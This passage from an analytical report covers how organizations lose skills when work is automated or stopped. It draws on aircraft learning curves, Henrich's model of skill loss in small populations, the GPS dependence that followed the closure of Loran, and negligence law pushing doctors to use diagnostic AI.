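A loss of 4% a month comes to about 39% a year. If a factory has the experience of building 100 aircraft and then stops, it has 61 aircraft's worth left after one year, 38 after two and 9 after five. A traditional industry rule of thumb is that doubling experience cuts the labour per aircraft by 20%. By that rule, the first aircraft after a one-year stop would take 17% more labour than the last one before the stop. After a five-year stop, it would take 2.2 times as much.

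The same equation applies when production slows without stopping. Experience settles at 25 times monthly production *q*, where monthly forgetting equals monthly production. A factory that builds four aircraft a month levels off at 100 aircraft's worth of experience. If it cuts production to two a month, its experience falls towards 50, and each aircraft eventually takes 25% more labour. An organization that delegates 90% of a task would keep a tenth of its experience, and the work people still did would take about twice as much labour per piece.

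These figures illustrate how the model behaves and are not suitable for forecasting an insurer's costs. Benkard studied one factory that was still operating, so applying his estimate to a complete stop goes beyond his data. The factory also laid off and moved many workers, and it switched partly to a new version of the aircraft, which made some of the old experience less useful. He accounted for the new version, but an organization with stable staff might lose experience more slowly. The factory could lose experience even if no individual worker forgot anything, because each worker who left took some of it away.

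### Small populations and complex skills

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that if know-how depends on people teaching one another, the number of practitioners may matter as much as how often each of them practises. In his model, each generation tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous one. Most learners do worse than the person they copy, but a few do better through luck or talent, and a larger population is more likely to produce such a learner.

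Average skill changes in each generation by:

Δz = −α + β(ln N + 0.577)

Here α measures how much skill is typically lost in copying, β measures how much learners' results vary, and *N* is the number of people who learn from one another. Skill grows only if *N* exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577). That takes 31 people for an easy skill with α/β of 4, and about 1,670 for a difficult one with α/β of 8. A shrinking population could therefore keep its simple skills but gradually lose its complex ones, even if everyone kept trying to learn them.

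Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived, and their tools were much simpler than those on the mainland. Bone tools and fish bones had disappeared from the archaeological record by about 3,500 years ago. Henrich argued that the isolated population was too small to maintain its more complex skills.

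Critics doubt both the history and the model. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' tools suited the way they lived, and people may stop fishing because hunting seals or gathering shellfish gives more food for the effort. In 2016, Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence does not show that population size explains such changes. Among hunter-gatherers in many regions, the complexity of tools is more closely related to the environment than to population size. However, other researchers found more kinds of fishing tools on Pacific islands with larger populations, so the dispute remains open.

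The effect in the model also depends on every learner being able to find and copy the best performer. If each learner copied a parent instead, average skill would change by −α + 0.577β, and population size would make no difference. Real professions fall between these extremes, since trainees learn from whoever works near them, but also from textbooks and conferences.

Mackenzie and Spinardi found no more than a few dozen fully experienced weapons designers in the United States, and that number was shrinking. This is a modern group small enough for its size to affect whether its skills survive. Henrich's formula cannot give the minimum safe size of such a group, because nobody has measured α or β for weapons design or for claims handling. But it suggests that an industry could lose its hardest skills while it still has enough people to practise the easier ones.

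### How far the comparison with AI goes

None of these capabilities was lost to automation. The government stopped making pits at Rocky Flats because of environmental and regulatory concerns, it stopped making Fogbank after warhead production ended, and Reagan dismissed the controllers for striking. When production stops, the plant closes, suppliers find other business and nobody produces examples for a newcomer to study. An office that delegates to AI still has customers, new claims and a record of each decision, and it doesn't need a specialized building, so restarting human work there should be easier than rebuilding Rocky Flats.

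But automation weakens the reasons for returning work to people. The government spent billions on plutonium pits because it had no other source of new ones. An office whose AI still works can have each claim decided more cheaply by the AI, and its trainees would have to compete with the AI for claims to practice on. The loss of junior posts could also leave the office with fewer former employees to call on than Raytheon had.

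The choice of cases exaggerates how hard rebuilding is. Fogbank became famous because NNSA missed its deadline, whereas a factory that restarts an old product on time attracts no audit. The cases therefore show that rebuilding can take a decade, but not how often it does. Histories of rebuilding also have the opposite bias, because they leave out capabilities that organizations wanted back but gave up on as too expensive.

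AI may also preserve know-how better than paper did. *Archives for the future* (Snead, 2026) reports that Los Alamos National Laboratory now records what its experts know, digitizes its archives and makes both available through AI tools. An earlier progress report shows the need for this work. The laboratory said it had digitized less than 10% of its research centre's collections and catalogued less than 10% of that, so staff could look up less than 1% of the whole in a digital catalogue. Automatic measurements could also capture things that nobody thinks important at the time, such as the impurity in Fogbank.

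A company can also copy a trained AI model exactly, including abilities that nobody could write down as instructions, which is more than a retiring expert can pass on. But the copy preserves the machine's way of doing the work, which helps the company keep the task automated but may be of little use to a person who has to do it by hand. To preserve human skill in claims handling, the office would need to record its handlers while they still decided difficult cases, including what they noticed and which documents they asked for. It could then test the record by having a few newcomers work from it while the handlers were still there to correct them.

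## Dependence on satellite navigation and timing

Dependence on satellite navigation grew mainly because governments removed the alternative equipment, not because people lost the skill of navigating without satellites. Mariners' textbooks still include the older methods, and for decades a ground-based radio system called Loran offered a similar service. The United States closed that system against the advice of its own experts, and most of Europe followed. Britain is now paying to build a modern version.

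### How satellites give position and time

The Global Positioning System (GPS) uses more than 30 American satellites. Each carries atomic clocks and broadcasts its location and the time the signal left. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so the signal's travel time gives the distance to the satellite.

The clock in an ordinary receiver is too inaccurate to measure this directly. The receiver therefore treats its own clock error as a fourth unknown, alongside its three coordinates, and uses signals from at least four satellites to solve for them. For each satellite *i*:

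√[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] = c(Rᵢ − b − Sᵢ)

The receiver is at (x, y, z) and the satellite is at (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ). Sᵢ is the time the signal left, Rᵢ is the time it arrived by the receiver's clock, *b* is how far ahead that clock is, and *c* is the speed of light. Once the receiver has solved for *b*, it can correct its clock, so anyone who buys a receiver to find a position also gets very accurate time. Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou work in much the same way.

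### How networks came to rely on the time

*Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019), a study by the research institute RTI International, describes how American industries adopted GPS. American telephone networks once got their timing from a group of atomic clocks that AT&T ran in Missouri. After the government broke up AT&T in 1984, the new companies did not want to depend on a competitor's clocks, and their digital networks needed more clocks. In the 1990s, an atomic clock cost $40,000 to $60,000, while a good GPS receiver cost about $10,000.

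Telephone companies had two cheap options for timing, GPS and Loran. Loran covered the continental United States by 1990, but by 1994 the government's commitment to it was in doubt, so the companies invested in GPS. When the government later proposed to close Loran, few of them objected. The government's hesitation had helped reduce demand for Loran, which made closure look reasonable.

Mobile networks increased this dependence. Neighbouring masts need synchronised clocks to pass a moving caller from one to the next, and many cannot get precise time from the wired network. The United States had more than 300,000 masts by the end of 2016, so companies fitted most of them with GPS receivers and fairly cheap backup clocks.

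Electricity companies use GPS time to compare conditions at distant points on the grid. When a line fails, a surge travels in both directions, and the difference between its arrival times at the two ends shows where the fault is. A timing error of one microsecond shifts the calculated location by about 150 metres. Financial firms use GPS to timestamp trades, although they need much less precision than it offers. Aircraft use GPS to follow routes and to determine the positions they broadcast to controllers and other aircraft.

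These companies' customers rarely see a GPS receiver. Someone whose phone call drops has no reason to suspect a satellite problem, so there is little public demand for a backup.

### The closure of Loran

The Allies used Loran during the Second World War. It worked from powerful transmitters on the ground. O'Connor and colleagues compare its later versions with GPS:

| | Position accurate to | Time accurate to |
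|---|---|---|
| Loran-C | 18–90 metres | 0.1 microseconds |
| eLoran, the planned upgrade | 8–20 metres | 0.01–0.05 microseconds |
| GPS, with corrections | 1.6–4 metres | 0.01 microseconds |

GPS was clearly better than Loran-C for finding a position. But Loran-C's timing was more than good enough for the power industry, which needs one-microsecond accuracy according to NIST, the US standards agency.

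An independent team that assessed eLoran for the government unanimously recommended completing the upgrade and keeping eLoran as the national backup for 20 years, according to a passage quoted in Panbo's *eLoran, dead on arrival?*. The government had already spent $160 million over ten years partly modernizing the stations, according to Inside GNSS's *USCG Publishes Loran-C Termination; DHS Says Not Needed for GPS Backup*.

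President Obama nevertheless called the system obsolete in May 2009, and in October Congress allowed its closure on two conditions. As the U.S. Coast Guard's *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010) explains, the Coast Guard had to certify that closure would not harm maritime safety, and the Department of Homeland Security had to certify that the country did not need Loran as a backup for GPS. Both did so, and the Coast Guard switched off most of the signal on 8 February 2010 and told mariners to move to GPS.

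At the time, the government had not decided whether GPS needed a backup. It could think that the country might need one and still reject Loran without contradicting itself, but keeping the stations would have cheaply preserved the option of using Loran while it decided.

The government expected to save $190 million. FPRI's *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error That Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010) called that figure dubious because it left out the cost of shutting down, demolishing and cleaning up the sites. Norway, France and other European countries closed their stations at the end of 2015. Britain kept one transmitter at Anthorn, in north-west England, which could still provide time but not a position by itself.

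### The replacement that Congress ordered

In December 2018, President Trump signed a law that requires the Secretary of Transportation to provide a "land-based, resilient, and reliable alternative timing system" to back up GPS, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations". The Department of Transportation tested technologies from 11 companies in 2020, but no national land-based service followed.

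The duty has since become looser. A recent copy of the statute published by PolicyRisk no longer contains the words "land-based", so a second satellite service might now satisfy it. The military is already buying such a service. The Space Force contracted with the satellite company OneWeb in November 2026 for positioning and timing from low orbit, according to *Space Force OneWeb Contract Adds GPS Backup* (2026) from the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for backups to GPS.

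### What an outage would cost

O'Connor and colleagues estimate that losing GPS for 30 days would cost the United States about $1 billion a day. They also estimate how much each industry benefited from GPS between 1984 and 2017, compared with what would have happened if only Loran and other older systems had been available.

| Industry | Benefit of GPS up to 2017 | Loss in a 30-day outage |
|---|---|---|
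| Shipping, fishing, boating and ports | Negligible | $10.4bn |
| Telecommunications | $686bn | $9.8bn |
| Vehicle fleets | $325bn | $4.1bn |
| Phone location services | $216bn | $2.9bn |
| Oil, gas and mining | $58bn | $2.5bn |
| Surveying and electricity | $64bn | $0.6bn |
| Finance | Negligible | Negligible |
| Farming, in the planting season only | $6bn | $15.1bn |

The maritime figures show how adopting a technology can become hard to undo. GPS gave the industry almost nothing that older systems could not have provided, but because Loran has gone, losing GPS would now cost it more than any other industry outside the planting season. Finance also gained almost nothing from GPS, but it still has alternatives, so the loss would barely affect it. How much an industry gained from a technology is a poor guide to how much it would lose by giving it up.

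The estimates are rough. For telecommunications, the researchers started with the roughly $550 million a day that mobile companies earn, then averaged seven experts' guesses about how quickly service would deteriorate. The estimated loss rises from $37 million on the first day to $431 million on the thirtieth, as backup clocks drift. Network operators' employees knew most about those clocks, but none agreed to an interview.

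The study leaves out aviation and several other industries, which makes its total too low. It also assumes that Galileo and the other satellite systems would fail along with GPS, which makes the total too high for a fault in GPS alone. The Commerce Department chose the 30-day length, and nobody knows whether a real outage could last that long. O'Connor and colleagues put the total between $16 billion and $35 billion.

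RNTF's *New UK Space Strategy has lots on Resilient PNT* (2026) quotes a British government estimate that losing satellite navigation would cost £1.4 billion for one day and £7.64 billion for a week. Britain's economy is roughly an eighth the size of America's, so its estimated daily loss is more than ten times as large relative to its economy, which shows how much these estimates depend on method. The British figures also imply that later days cost less than the first, whereas the American telecommunications losses grow. Which pattern is right depends on whether people adapt faster than their equipment deteriorates.

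### The 13-microsecond error

On 25 and 26 January 2016, a fault in GPS ground software provided a small natural test of this dependence. After the US Air Force removed its oldest GPS satellite from service, the fault caused 15 other satellites to broadcast bad data for almost 14 hours. Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues explain in *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly* that the fault affected only the correction that converts GPS time to Coordinated Universal Time, the world's civil time standard. Receivers do not use that correction to find positions, so navigation continued normally. By contrast, a 13-microsecond error in a satellite's distance signal would have changed the measured distance by almost four kilometres.

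Many thousands of clocks went wrong, according to Yao, Lombardi and colleagues (2017) in *The effects of the January 2016 UTC offset anomaly on GPS-controlled clocks*. One company's timing equipment set off nearly 2,500 alarms, according to GPS World's *World dodges GPS bullet*, and engineers detected the error throughout the electric power industry. But a timing expert told the BBC that he knew of no effects the public would have noticed. The BBC report, reproduced in RNTF's *GPS Error Caused ’12 hours of problems’ for Companies*, attributes this to backup clocks.

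Better receivers would have prevented the trouble. The bad correction was dated May 2014, and under the GPS specification a correction is normally valid for only six days. Receivers that checked the date rejected it, and every user worldwide could also receive at least one correct version. Britain's remaining eLoran signal was unaffected, according to measurements by the timing company Chronos Technology (2016).

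The event is weak evidence about the effects of a long outage. Most experts whom O'Connor and colleagues consulted thought that mobile masts could run for about 24 hours on their own clocks, so the error ended before many of those clocks would have drifted far. A wrong signal also poses a different problem from a missing one, because a receiver that accepts a false time may not switch to its backup clock as it would if it lost the signal.

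### Jamming from the Baltic to the Gulf

Deliberate interference is now much more common than accidental failure. Jamming drowns out the weak satellite signals with a stronger signal, and spoofing imitates them so that receivers calculate a false time or position.

Interference with satellite navigation has become routine for airlines around the Baltic. Sweden's transport agency had received 733 reports of it by late August 2025, compared with 55 in all of 2023. Airliners can usually continue with inertial navigation, which tracks their own movements, and with radio beacons on the ground, but airports without suitable ground equipment are more vulnerable. The approach to Tartu, in Estonia, relied on GPS, and Finnair suspended flights there in April 2024 after interference forced two aircraft to turn back. It resumed them about a month later, once the airport had an approach that used ground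 beacons, which the pilots already knew how to fly.

The war that began in February 2026 has made the problem worse in the Gulf. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reports that by November, jamming was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation. Most of these ships can't have been passing through the Strait of Hormuz. *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from UKMTO, the British office that monitors shipping in the region, lists only 39 full transits in a week in early August, about 4% of the pre-war average. Even before the war, the average was only about 140 a day.

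The sparse traffic also makes it hard to judge how well crews are coping, since there are fewer ships to collide with. The risk is easier to see in busier waters such as the Red Sea, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah in May 2025. Ship-tracking analysts suspected jamming.

A much milder case occurred off California on 29 January 2026. At least seven ships approaching Los Angeles and Long Beach had trouble with GPS within an hour, probably because of a military test. The tracking signal from one container ship showed it moving at more than 100 knots. Haley and Goward (2026) report in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* that all the ships reached port safely. But the sky was clear, visibility was good and the worst false positions lasted only minutes, so the incident is weak evidence about whether crews could manage without GPS for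 a week in fog. Haley and Goward urge crews to practise navigating without satellites.

### Satellite navigation and spatial memory

Some researchers think that satellite navigation weakens the memory people use to find their way. In 2020, the neuroscientists Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot published a study in which they tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments. Drivers who had used GPS more over their lives tended to have worse spatial memory when they had to navigate without it. The researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and spatial memory tended to decline most in those who had used GPS most since the first test.

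The follow-up makes it less likely that people simply use GPS because their memory is already poor. But nobody assigned the drivers to use or avoid it, so something else, such as driving less or exploring fewer new places, could explain both the heavier use and the decline. The follow-up also had only 13 people. With a sample that small, an observed correlation of −0.68, the figure Park and colleagues used in their model, would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.9.

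Even if the effect is real, it involves a different skill from the one a ship's officer uses. A driver remembers streets and turnings, whereas an officer takes bearings and plots them on a chart. Officers could lose that skill through lack of practice even if their spatial memory stayed the same, and could keep it through training even if their memory for streets got worse.

### Why warnings changed so little

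Almost everyone benefits from a backup signal, but no single company benefits enough to build one. Suppose a backup costs $100 million a year and saves each of 200 companies $1 million a year. Together they would save $200 million, but a company that built the backup alone would spend $100 million to save $1 million. Each company would also prefer to let the others pay, because anyone with a receiver can use a broadcast signal. A company that charged for a backup would also have to compete with GPS, which is free and nearly always works.

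Governments can solve this by paying for the backup themselves, but the agency that pays may not be the one that benefits. The Coast Guard ran Loran for navigation and said it had never intended the system as a backup for GPS. By 2010 the mariners it served had largely switched to satellite navigation, and much of the benefit of keeping Loran would have gone to telephone and electricity companies. Closing Loran made sense for the Coast Guard's budget, even if it was a bad decision for the country.

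Failures are rare, which further weakens the case for a backup. The 2016 error caused engineers a day of trouble, but the public didn't notice it and had no reason to demand action. China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Korea had different worries, and all four kept Loran running, according to Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026). South Korea has been upgrading its stations to eLoran after repeated jamming from North Korea. Relying on an American signal was an obvious military risk for China and Russia, which may explain why they kept a land-based system even after launching their own satellites.

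Britain is now following them. Its space strategy commits £71 million to an eLoran network and £248 million to a National Timing Centre that will supply time from the ground. The government wants a satellite link to carry time from the centre to the eLoran transmitters by 2030. Canada has only a proposal for eLoran, according to RNTF's *eLoran proposal in Canada, research in Europe* (2026).

The British investment could be worthwhile even if a long outage is unlikely. If eLoran prevented a quarter of the £7.64 billion loss from a week without satellites, it would save about £1.9 billion. The £71 million would then pay for itself if the chance of one such outage during the network's life were above about 4%. Running costs and new receivers would raise that threshold, perhaps considerably.

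### Should the fallback be people or another machine?

Timing has to be done by a machine because nobody can count microseconds. The telephone companies that adopted GPS were replacing atomic clocks, not people, so going back to atomic clocks or adding eLoran would change the supplier rather than return work to people. The danger came from so many networks depending on the same source.

A backup reduces that danger only if it can keep working when the first system fails. A low-orbit satellite service would help if GPS had a software fault, but a severe solar storm might damage both. Optical fibre is another option. In a NIST test, a timing signal sent over fibre stayed stable to within a tenth of a microsecond, but the researchers were still trying to make the time accurate to one microsecond. They also note that after a power failure the fibre link would need GPS or another time source to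 recalibrate. Britain's planned satellite link to its eLoran transmitters could also fail in a solar storm, although atomic clocks at the transmitters could keep good time for a while.

Human skill is still useful for finding a position. An officer can check a ship's position with radar, landmarks and depth soundings, and the US Navy has resumed teaching navigation by the stars. These methods are cheap to preserve compared with a national radio network. But they cannot replace GPS at container ports, which use it to track where their machines have put thousands of boxes.

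Someone also has to notice when two machines disagree. In June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles off course, with about 1,500 people on board. The cable to its GPS antenna had come loose more than a day earlier, and the receiver had switched to estimating the position from speed and heading. The ship also had a working Loran receiver, which could have revealed the error, but the officers did not compare the two positions. A claims office that bought a second AI as a backup would likewise need someone to compare the two systems' decisions, and enough skilled claims handlers to work out which was right.

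## Legal duties to use automated systems

Courts can make an automated system harder to give up by making people who work without it pay for the accidents it would have prevented. The effect is similar to when governments closed Loran, a radio alternative to satellite navigation, except that the older way of working remains available.

Most such claims are for negligence. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and so caused the injury. The standard is what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done. For a doctor, that means the skill of a reasonably competent doctor in the same field. A bad outcome does not prove negligence, because some patients die even with good care. New technology changes what is reasonable, so a doctor who works as well as they did ten years ago can become negligent by not keeping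 up.

### Tugs without working radios

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had predicted stronger winds, and four other tows had taken shelter. Both captains had their own radios aboard, but the sets did not work, and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them.

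In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court found a tug owner liable for not equipping its tugs with radios, even though only one towing company supplied them. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and the forecasts it received would have sent the tugs to shelter. In the opinion, reproduced in Whitney's *Case brief*, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

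After this case, an industry could not avoid liability simply by agreeing to ignore a useful device. If even one company adopts a device early, injured people can use that as evidence that the others should have adopted it too. But a legal duty to use a machine does not always take work away from people. A radio only gave a captain more information, and he still had to decide whether to shelter.

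### The Hand formula in a hospital

Hand later put the reasoning into a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of that harm.

A hospital deciding whether to buy AI that detects bleeding in the brain could look at *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, which covers 3,902 emergency scans, 176 of them with bleeding. The first radiologist missed 24 bleeds that at least one of the three AI products found. A second radiologist found 16 of those, leaving eight that only AI caught.

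At the same rates, a hospital that does 10,000 scans a year would find about 62 more bleeds with AI if one radiologist reads each scan, and about 21 more if two do. The money in this example is invented. If each missed bleed causes an average of $10,000 of harm, and the AI costs $400,000 a year including the time spent on false alarms, the formula gives:

| | One radiologist per scan | Two radiologists per scan |
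|---|---|---|
| Extra bleeds found with AI | 62 | 21 |
| Harm prevented (P × L) | $620,000 | $210,000 |
| Cost of the AI (B) | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Negligent to work without AI? | Yes | No |

The example favors AI because it combines the findings of three products, while a hospital would probably buy only one. Juries also judge what is reasonable much more loosely than in this example.

The formula can also count against keeping people. Once the hospital has the AI, the 16 bleeds that the second radiologist found no longer justify employing one, because the AI would have caught them. A second radiologist is then worth the cost only if they find enough bleeds that both the AI and the first radiologist miss. The hospital might therefore stop double reading without breaching any duty, and would then depend more on the AI.

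### Would the law require AI in medicine?

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, argue that negligence law could make medicine worse. Once AI is clearly better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis, doctors will be negligent if they do not use it. They will then be afraid to overrule it, and hospitals will employ fewer of them. Eventually, too few experts may remain to produce the data needed to retrain the AI and check its work.

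The first step has happened before, at different speeds. In 1910, a Washington State court declined to treat the failure to take an X-ray as clear proof of negligence. By 1928, an Oregon court had accepted that this failure could be enough to support a claim, and by 1961 the duty to take X-rays was well established. Automated defibrillators became standard for first responders about ten years after the first articles on their clinical use.

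Electronic fetal monitors are a more worrying precedent, because the legal duty to use them outlasted the evidence that justified it. Early studies suggested that monitoring babies' heartbeats during labour would halve deaths and cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined this, but juries continued to find doctors negligent, and hospitals still used the monitors in about 85% of American births.

American courts used to give doctors more protection than tug owners, by accepting common medical practice as a defence. By 2009, almost half the states had moved to a standard of reasonable care. Froomkin and colleagues expect the legal pressure to use AI to remain weaker in the other states until AI is already common. That pressure could then grow quickly, because a hospital can send scans to AI over the internet without installing expensive machines.

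But an AI that is better on average may not be better for a particular hospital's patients and scanners. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz argues that doctors should have a duty to use or rely on AI only if their institution has endorsed it and they know enough about it to make an informed judgement. Froomkin and colleagues also assume that the AI reduces one kind of error without increasing another. Some products in use do not meet that condition. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 12 of the 65 radiologists surveyed agreed that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable.

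### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

The second step, that doctors will be afraid to overrule AI, depends partly on how juries treat them. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 members of the public. Each read about a radiologist who had missed something on a scan and was being sued. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. For a missed brain bleed, the results included:

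| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| AI had also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI had also missed it, and how often AI's all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| AI had found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

A radiologist who misses a bleed is therefore in a weaker position if an AI found it than if the hospital had no AI. But the AI also prevents some misses, so this is not necessarily a reason to avoid buying one. If every missed bleed led to a trial, a radiologist would lose fewer cases with the AI unless they dismissed more than about three quarters of its correct alerts, since 56% is about three quarters of 75%.

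Lawsuits also give jurors a misleading sample of the AI's work, because nobody sues when a radiologist rightly ignores a false alert. In the comparison of three AI products, at least one radiologist or AI reported a bleed on 385 scans, and 209 of those scans turned out to have none. Jurors who know only that the AI was right this time may think the radiologist ignored an obvious warning.

The order of work also affects blame. In a second experiment, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after looking at the scan only once, following the AI's alert, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked once before the alert and again after it. Michael Bernstein, who worked on both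 experiments, told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but reduces liability.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested treatment decisions instead of missed diagnoses. It repeated and extended an American experiment from 2020, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy, which the AI had either recommended or advised against. They then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. The study included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries.

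| Group and dose given | AI agreed with the doctor | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults, standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| 1,202 US adults, non-standard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults, standard dose | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| 1,358 German adults, non-standard dose | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German doctors, standard dose | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| 248 German doctors, non-standard dose | 6.07 | 5.31 |

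Tacconelli and colleagues emphasize that participants judged a doctor about equally whether he or she accepted or rejected non-standard advice. Two effects nearly cancel out here, because a doctor who rejects the advice loses approval for disagreeing with the AI but gains it for giving the standard dose. Among Americans, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the patient received, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.29. The German results point the same way but are less consistent. Agreement made a statistically significant difference only for the standard dose among the public, and only for the non-standard dose among doctors.

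These experiments probably measure first reactions better than verdicts. Participants did not hear lawyers argue or discuss the case with other jurors, and in the chemotherapy study every average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, even for doctors who had rejected the AI's advice.

Radiologists do not seem inclined to defer to AI. Only two of the 65 in the survey said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. But a doctor who distrusts an alert may still order another scan in case a jury later sees the alert. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments with radiologists, told Penn State that this caution leads to extra tests and anxiety for patients. Pilots may have had a similar incentive for decades. Froomkin and colleagues quote a 1983 article on autopilot lawsuits, which says a court may infer negligence if a pilot switched to manual control in a crisis.

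### Would human practice and data disappear?

The third step is that doctors will practise less. Studies of colonoscopy are so far mixed on whether using AI makes doctors less skilled, but a hospital that stops employing specialists loses their skill in any case. Froomkin and colleagues expect hospitals to pay for both AI and doctors at first, then cut the doctors to save money. Liability could slow this if juries are more lenient towards radiologists who read a scan before seeing the AI's answer. Hospitals would then have a legal reason to give radiologists regular unaided practice, although they would have to pay for the time.

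The last step, the loss of data, depends on the disease. AI for reading scans usually learns from images that experts have labelled. If a manufacturer invents a sharper scanner, the AI needs labelled images from it, and by then few experts may be left to label them. An older AI could label the new images only if many patients had both kinds of scan. That would be harmless for photographs of skin, but CT scans would expose patients to extra radiation.

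A comment published by Equitable Growth, an American economic research group, objects that doctors will still find out afterwards whether a diagnosis was right. This is a good objection for a brain bleed, which may soon become obvious, but a weaker one for a slow-growing tumour, which may take years to appear if missed. If AI also chose the treatment, its mistakes could stay hidden. For example, if it always recommended a drug for a certain cancer, nobody would learn whether radiation worked better. Hospitals could avoid this by running trials that randomly assign some patients to other reasonable treatments, but someone would have to design and pay for them.

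Froomkin and colleagues would prevent the whole sequence by defining the standard of care as AI plus meaningful review by a doctor. They concede that this would be expensive and that "meaningful" is vague. The review may also produce little data. If an AI reads 10,000 scans a year and gets 1% wrong, reviewers who catch a fifth of the errors produce 20 useful corrections a year. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.1%, they produce two.

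### Courts, professions and insurers

Court decisions are a poor guide to how far legal duties to use automated systems have developed, because most malpractice cases settle privately or take years. Some of the clearest rulings concern people who trusted AI too much. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

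Professional bodies have mostly tried to keep people responsible without requiring them to use AI. In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license American doctors, advised that doctors remain responsible for decisions they make with AI. The American Bar Association told lawyers the same year to check AI's output. It added that lawyers might eventually need such tools to do some tasks competently, which could create a duty to use AI.

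Insurance can instead give firms a reason to keep people checking AI's work or to avoid AI. Some business insurers have begun to offer policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI, so a firm with such a policy would have to pay for the AI's mistakes itself.

### When governments require automation directly

Regulators can require automation without waiting for an accident. Airliners flying between 29,000 and 41,000 feet used to stay at least 2,000 feet apart vertically. Aviation authorities reduced this to 1,000 feet, starting over the North Atlantic in 1997, and required aircraft in this airspace to have automatic altitude control. The change increased the number of cruising levels from seven to 13. Returning to the old spacing would therefore remove almost half the levels, even if every pilot could still fly by hand.

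A 2009 US law offered payments to hospitals and doctors who used electronic health records. They could legally stay on paper, but from 2015 those who did could lose some of their Medicare income. The government has since changed the programme's name and many of its requirements, but has not returned to treating paper and electronic records equally.

A legal mandate to use an automated system can be slow to take effect. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes one for automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when the driver does not react in time. Congress ordered a rule in 2021, and the road safety regulator, NHTSA, issued it in 2024. The rule would require new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA expected this to save at least 360 lives a year. Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider,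 then sued in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025.

NHTSA has proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Its administrator said the technology had progressed less than expected (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Twenty carmakers have already kept a voluntary promise to fit some form of automatic braking to nearly all their light vehicles, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). Repealing the rule would therefore probably not remove automatic braking from cars, though it might leave them with less capable systems.

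None of these three policies has been repealed, but an earlier requirement was struck down. In the 1970s, an American rule effectively required anti-lock brakes on heavy trucks. A federal appeals court threw out that part of the rule in 1978, after the systems had proved unreliable on the road. Going back was fairly easy because the trucks still had ordinary brakes and drivers still knew how to use them. The government required anti-lock brakes again in the 1990s, when the technology had improved.

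### Rules that keep people involved

The European Union's AI Act takes the opposite approach for AI it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design such systems so that the people in charge can understand their limits, notice when they go wrong, override their output, stop them safely and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

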